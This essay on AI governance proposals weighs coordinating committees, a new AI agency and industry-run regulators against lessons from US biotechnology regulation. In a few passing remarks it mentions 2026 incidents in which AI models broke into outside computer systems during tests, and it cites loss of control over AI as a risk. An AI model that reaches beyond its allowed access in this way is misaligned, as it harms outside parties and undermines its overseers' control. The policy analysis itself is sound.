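Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, made the fullest proposal for a coordinator in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). Each emerging technology would have a Governance Coordination Committee, and they named AI as a good candidate for a pilot. As part of their evidence, they quote the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, who wrote that the many statutes and agencies covering biotechnology had "created confusion among regulated industry and the public".

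The committee would keep track of laws and voluntary schemes, report gaps and overlaps, give interested parties a forum for debate, and collect research in one place. It would try codes of conduct, standards and certification first, and recommend legislation only where those were impossible or insufficient. It would have to avoid usurping the agencies' authority.

These limits make the committee easier to accept, but they also make it weak. It might have warned before 2026 that nobody was supervising tests of powerful models, but it could not have made a company isolate them. Marchant and Wallach leave open where the committee's authority would come from, whom it would answer to and who would fund it. They are wary of relying on industry money alone. An earlier council on nanotechnology relied mainly on annual membership fees of $50,000 from companies, and some advocacy groups were reluctant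 to join.

A coordinator could have more power than the committee that coordinated American biotechnology policy in 1986, which had no statute behind it. The UK government had asked existing regulators to apply common principles to AI without new statutory powers. In *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies (2024) studied how the UK regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They concluded that both the regulators and the central bodies supporting them need money and legal powers, including the power to demand information and investigate harm. A central body with these powers could have investigated the 2026 incidents without being invited. If it could also forbid a test or a release, it would effectively be an AI agency.

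### Boundaries, courts and capture

A new agency would not eliminate overlaps between agencies. The AI Now Institute points out that Congress would have to define its jurisdiction, then move work out of existing agencies or arrange for them to collaborate. It is also unclear which companies belong to the AI industry. If any company that develops AI for its own use counts, Walmart is an AI company. An agency that covered only the most capable models would have fewer boundaries to settle, but it could still conflict with other agencies. If it suspended a model that a medical device relied on, hospitals would lose a product that FDA considered safe, and Congress would need to have decided which agency's judgement prevailed.

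AI Now also warns that the Supreme Court has made agencies easier to challenge. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022 they have expected clear authorisation from Congress on questions of great economic and political importance. AI Now recommends writing the agency's powers explicitly into its founding statute. Yet these rulings may hurt the sectoral approach more than a new agency, because that approach relies on interpreting old laws to cover new technologies. A court today would decide for itself whether to accept a reading like EPA's, which treated living microbes as "chemical substances". This is a good reason to pass a new law, whichever agency enforces it.

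Capture is a more serious worry for an agency that oversees only a handful of rich companies, since those companies would also employ most of the experts. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicants pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, on terms the agency negotiates with industry. Brookings compares a federal licence to a moat around a castle and is not surprised that dominant companies favour licensing. A dedicated scheme can also be slow to change. Australia began a major review of its gene technology scheme in 2017 and was still working on the resulting legislation in 2025, far longer than it takes for AI models to become obsolete.

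### An industry-run regulator

Many people worried about speed and expertise have turned to a third option, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body to vet the most capable models before release (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Within a week, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Four months earlier, it had asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body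 of their own (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors private expertise but argues in its 2026 proposal against concentrating it in one body. Congress at first left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in, then gave the SEC much more control in 1975 after gaps in self-regulation became clear. Cato expects federal control over a self-regulatory body for AI to grow in the same way. The Constitution limits how far Congress can hand coercive power to private parties, so a body that could keep a company out of the market would need close federal supervision, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

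Cato instead proposes chartering several private evaluation bodies, each answering to an existing agency. One for cybersecurity might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. They would develop standards, test models and audit developers. Government would still decide whether to compel disclosure, impose penalties or block a model, or an agency would review those decisions before they took effect. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models the system covers and set a minimum level of testing.

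Cato's proposal is close to the 1986 design with private testers added, but it improves on that design by sorting by type of danger rather than mostly by intended use. A model with no particular use can still have a measurable ability to break into computers, and a cybersecurity body would have had an obvious interest in tests like Anthropic's. But Cato also lists loss of control over AI among the real risks, and no existing department is an obvious choice to handle it. Cato leaves the Commerce centre only a "small class of questions that resist domain-by-domain treatment". Since those questions include who is covered and how strict the minimum tests are, the centre would hold much of the power that Cato hoped to spread around.

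Other writers object to relying on the industry. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role but not let them replace public oversight. Smakman and Davies want regulators and independent bodies to develop the tests, so that companies cannot game them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, is more concerned about political control and prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House. That concern applies to any agency whose head the president can dismiss, including the departments that would supervise Cato's evaluation bodies.

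## What forty years of biotechnology regulation show about gaps and coordination

People who would leave AI to existing agencies and people who want a new body disagree about whether old statutes fit new products, whether agencies can settle disputes when nobody can overrule them, and whether the government can update such an arrangement. Biotechnology regulation has partly tested all three points. Much of the evidence comes from people who want biotechnology products to reach the market faster, so it covers delay far better than safety.

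### A mosquito, a papaya and a mushroom

In 2022 Congress asked the bipartisan National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to review the field. Its January 2026 discussion paper, *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, compares a slow case with a quick one. The slow case is a mosquito engineered to have only male offspring, which do not bite. The quick one is the Rainbow papaya, which carries a gene from the ringspot virus that makes it resistant to the virus.

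| | Rainbow papaya | Engineered mosquito |
|---|---|---|
| First application | 1991, to USDA for field trials | 2010, to USDA for field trials |
| Change of lead agency | None | USDA to FDA in 2011, later FDA to EPA |
| Main steps | USDA-regulated trials, 1992–1995; review by all three agencies, 1996–1997 | FDA environmental assessment, 2011–2016; application for EPA trials, 2018–2020; EPA-regulated trials, 2021–2024 |
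| Result | Approval after 6 years | No US approval after 15 years |

The mosquito moved between agencies because three laws could plausibly cover it. USDA has authority over threats to plant and animal health. FDA's statute defines a drug broadly enough to include anything meant to change how an animal's body works, so the inserted DNA could count as an animal drug. EPA regulates pesticides, and the insect is meant to reduce the number of mosquitoes. In 2017, after the developer had spent about six years with FDA, the agency announced that mosquitoes intended to shrink the mosquito population were pesticides and therefore EPA's responsibility.

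In *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution*, Hoffmann (1989) expected companies to engineer animals that nobody would eat, and thought it questionable to regulate them under the rules for animal drugs. She also recounted earlier disputes, including one in which USDA and FDA argued for more than a year over whether Genentech's interferon for cattle was a veterinary biologic or an animal drug.

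The papaya also went through three agencies, so overlap alone does not explain the mosquito's delay. But the papaya was a crop, and each agency knew what it had to check. It also helped that USDA had supported the research and that the virus was destroying Hawaii's papaya farms. The handoffs cannot account for all fifteen years either, since Brazil began reviewing the mosquito in 2011 and took nine years to approve its sale. *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies*, a chapter of NSCEB's April 2025 report, offers a closer comparison with similar mosquitoes that developers had modified without biotechnology. Those went to EPA, which approved them in five years.

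Old statutes can also leave a product without a reviewer. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make a white button mushroom that browns more slowly. He deleted a few letters of DNA from a gene for a browning enzyme and left no added DNA in the mushroom. In April 2016 USDA confirmed that its biotechnology rule did not cover the mushroom because it was not a plant pest and had no genes from one. EPA had no role because the mushroom did not involve a pesticide. FDA's food law still applied, but consulting the agency before sale was voluntary.

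USDA had reviewed apples with much the same trait because their developer had used a plant pest to insert DNA. The mushroom may well have been as safe as any other, but USDA did not have to determine that before allowing it.

The mosquito case suggests that AI regulators could have trouble wherever a seller can describe a product's purpose in two ways. A chatbot sold to treat depression is a medical device, while one sold for companionship probably is not, even if lonely and depressed people use both in the same way. The mushroom case shows the risk of deciding what to regulate by how it was made. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would miss a model that matched a covered model's abilities with less training, much as USDA's rule missed a mushroom with the same trait as a regulated apple.

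### A committee that could not decide

The White House expected agencies to disagree and at first planned a fairly strong body to deal with their disagreements. Its 1984 proposal would have given five agencies scientific advisory committees and placed a Biotechnology Science Board above them. The board would have reported to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, evaluated how the committees reviewed applications and developed guidelines for shared problems. Commenters called the two tiers cumbersome, and companies feared another hurdle.

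In November 1985 the White House replaced the planned board with the Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, made up of senior officials from USDA, EPA, FDA, NIH and the National Science Foundation. Its job was to share information, encourage consistent reviews and identify gaps in the science. It could advise agencies but not overrule them. Hoffmann notes that it had neither the board's supervisory powers nor its authority to review.

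The committee wrote the 1986 framework's definitions of which microbes needed close review, including those that combined genes from different genera. It then objected when EPA tried to put that definition into a regulation. *Biotechnology* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, traces the dispute and relies heavily on interviews with EPA officials.

In May 1988 EPA sent a draft rule to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews regulations for the White House. The rule would have required companies to notify EPA before selling products made with any microbe that combined genetic material from different genera. The coordinating committee said this would cover more products than the risk justified. EPA replied that nobody could easily predict which combinations of traits would be dangerous, and that the Toxic Substances Control Act requires notice because a substance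 is new, whether or not it is risky. The committee maintained its objection but never specified how a risk-based rule should work.

EPA withdrew the draft in February 1989 and sought public comments, which were mixed. A working group then gave the committee four options, but the committee could not agree on any of them and disbanded around December 1989. The matter passed to the vice president's Council on Competitiveness, a White House body whose job included reducing regulatory burdens. The council's working group proposed a new definition in 1990, and EPA rewrote its rule to match, but the White House dropped that definition in February 1992. EPA finally issued a rule in April 1997 that returned to the test of combining genera. By then the voluntary arrangement for small field tests had lasted almost eleven years.

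William Graham, the president's science adviser, suspended the committee two years after its creation because he wanted a group more directly under his control, according to Baskin, in *Graham Shakes Up U.S. Biotech Panel*. It was active again by 1988. Mervis, in *Critics Rip U.S. Biotechnology Panel*, describes complaints that it met in secret and encroached on the agencies' authority. The committee could draw the second complaint despite having so little power because its members could help block a rule at OMB, although they could not write a better one.

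*A call for congressional action* attributes the committee's failure to its lack of statutory authority. That is probably right but incomplete. A statute could have given someone the power to settle the argument, but not a way to measure the risk of a microbe nobody had released before. The Council on Competitiveness had more political influence than the committee, and the White House still changed its answer within two years.

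### Advice in 1989 and in 2026

Just as the committee was disappearing, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends better procedures to agencies, published advice on how to improve it. ACUS saw no need yet for legislation on coordination. It wanted the president to make the committee a priority, add members from other agencies and open its meetings to the public. The committee would gather facts and share information, while OMB would keep responsibility for uniform policy.

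ACUS also asked the White House and Congress to survey the whole field for gaps. The survey was meant to distinguish cases where an agency had chosen not to regulate from cases where it lacked the authority, which would have included the mushroom.

NSCEB, by contrast, wants Congress to pass the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. It counted more than 15 federal offices and programmes with some part in regulating biotechnology, and found none with the power to "adjudicate overlapping jurisdictions". The new office would bring regulators together, map the steps for each type of product and run a single entry point for applications, but the agencies would keep their powers.

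If the office could not settle a dispute, NSCEB would let the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB, decide which path a product should follow. This would supply the power the 1985 committee lacked. It would also give the final decision to the part of the White House where EPA's rule stalled in 1988, and whose main expertise is the costs and benefits of regulation.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. ACUS wrote only three years after the framework began. It limited its conclusion to experience so far and told Congress to keep watching. Its plan was never properly tested, because the committee it hoped to revive was already defunct. Decades of further disputes give NSCEB a better basis for asking for legislation.

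A new office could still fail. *Creating Clear Regulatory Pathways for Biotechnology* (2026) summarises a January meeting of former officials held by the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The officials supported better coordination but thought that bodies without a budget or the authority to resolve disputes tend to end up doing little more than holding meetings. They cited a board that grew out of President Biden's 2022 order on the bioeconomy. Agencies gave it staff time and settled disagreements while senior White House officials led it. The board remained in place after the order was rescinded but lost its influence.

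Agencies sometimes cooperate well without any such office. *A call for congressional action* credits USDA, EPA and FDA with "exceptional coordination" over the past several years. Some delays have nothing to do with coordination. Experts told NSCEB that FDA had nine employees working on the safety of food from engineered plants and microbes, and that EPA had six reviewing commercial applications for certain microbes. USDA's plant and animal health service received 43 requests for review in 2023, after averaging 4.5 a year for three decades.

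An AI council of agency officials could easily repeat the 1985 committee's history. Its members might agree on what counts as a high-risk model, then disagree when one agency tried to make companies follow the definition. Someone would need the power to settle the dispute, preferably by a deadline, and the agencies would need enough staff to act on the decision. If only an executive order established the council, the next president could end it.

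### Policy statements, rules and statutes

The White House has updated the framework twice. The 1992 update told agencies to oversee the release of biotechnology products only where the risk was unreasonable. GAO pointed out that the update gave no specific directions for doing this, which left EPA unsure whether its latest draft was acceptable. In 2015, the White House asked for clearer rules, a long-term strategy and an independent study of future products, which the National Academies carried out. The second update followed in January 2017. It clarified the agencies' roles but did not change their legal powers.

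Most of the substantial changes have come from the agencies' own rules and guidance, which have taken a long time. Scientists first used CRISPR as a gene-editing tool in 2012. According to *A call for congressional action*, USDA finished a rule that took account of gene-edited plants in 2020, EPA completed one for edited plants that make their own pesticides in 2023, and FDA issued guidance on edited food plants in 2024.

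USDA's 2020 rule was the most ambitious of these. It exempted some plants with genetic changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and it sped up other reviews. Farm and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 Judge James Donato of the federal court in Northern California struck the rule down, finding that USDA had not justified it adequately. The ruling brought back the older system, so many developers could again face long and costly permitting. But the mushroom had escaped review under that system, so the ruling did not simply make oversight stricter. In November 2025 *A call for congressional action* still listed the 2020 rule as vacated and the 2017 update as the basic policy.

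Members of Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act in both chambers in April 2025. In January 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) was still asking Congress to pass it. The former officials who met that month supported legislation but doubted Congress would pass any soon. They expected more from written agreements between agencies, which are quicker to make than laws but easier to abandon.

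This record suggests that an AI framework will be hard to adjust as the technology changes. The White House can revise a policy statement quickly, but the revision gives agencies no new powers and may disrupt rules they are already drafting, as happened to EPA in 1992. An agency rule has legal force, but it takes years and a court can undo it. USDA finished its rule eight years after the first use of CRISPR, which is twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. Congress could shorten the process for AI by specifying in a statute who may change the definitions and how often they must review them.

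### Bad structure or bad regulators?

NSCEB blames the delays on fragmented oversight and on laws that predate biotechnology. Others think the structure is mostly sound but the agencies have misused it. ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, told the government that the main fault was every agency's drift from the framework's principles, rather than gaps or unclear roles. Under those principles, regulation should avoid unreasonable risk instead of seeking zero risk, and an agency should identify a credible hazard before it restricts a product. ITIF thinks USDA has come closest to following them, and that FDA's veterinary centre has strayed furthest by asking developers to prove the safety of edited animals whose traits already occur in nature.

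Henry Miller, the founding director of FDA's Office of Biotechnology, similarly argues in *The Media and I* that the 1986 framework "got the science right" but that USDA and EPA spent almost forty years getting it wrong. He regards the 2020 rule as USDA's overdue correction and the court's decision as a return to the 1980s.

The papaya gives this view some support, since the agencies approved it fairly quickly under the same division of responsibility. But USDA's and EPA's triggers already depended partly on technique in 1986, so they could hardly have drifted from a purely product-based policy. Better principles would also have done little to help the mosquito's developer work out which agency to approach.

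The two sides agree on more than their diagnoses suggest. NSCEB also complains that the way a product is made too often triggers a review, and it wants exemptions for familiar products. It reports that developers and others "overwhelmingly support" the Coordinated Framework and its product-based approach, even though they find the system slow and uncertain. This is evidence that the companies subject to the system do not want to abolish it. But developers have an interest in lighter regulation, so their support does not show that the approach protects anyone else.

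Approval times do not show whether a review was worthwhile, because a long review may prevent harm or may keep a useful product off the market for no benefit. Dengue infections may be at stake in the mosquito case. In *The Mosquito Man Was Right*, Adalja (2026) reports that three Florida counties declared emergencies in September 2026 over locally acquired dengue, after a woman died of an infection she caught there. He argues that modern tools for suppressing mosquitoes are sitting unused. NSCEB reports a 90 percent fall in dengue-spreading mosquitoes in Brazil, which offers some support, but that figure measures mosquitoes rather than illnesses, so it cannot show how many Florida cases an earlier approval would have prevented.

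The safety record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Hoffmann judged in 1989 that existing rules generally covered the health and safety risks, and that confusion and duplication were the larger problems. A later Environmental Law Institute commentary cites the lack of any evidence of adverse health or environmental effects as a key reason farming and food companies adopted the technology so widely. That record could be the result of careful review or of products that were never very dangerous. If the products were never very dangerous, the record is weak evidence that the same division of responsibility among agencies would contain AI models that have already broken into outside computer systems during tests.
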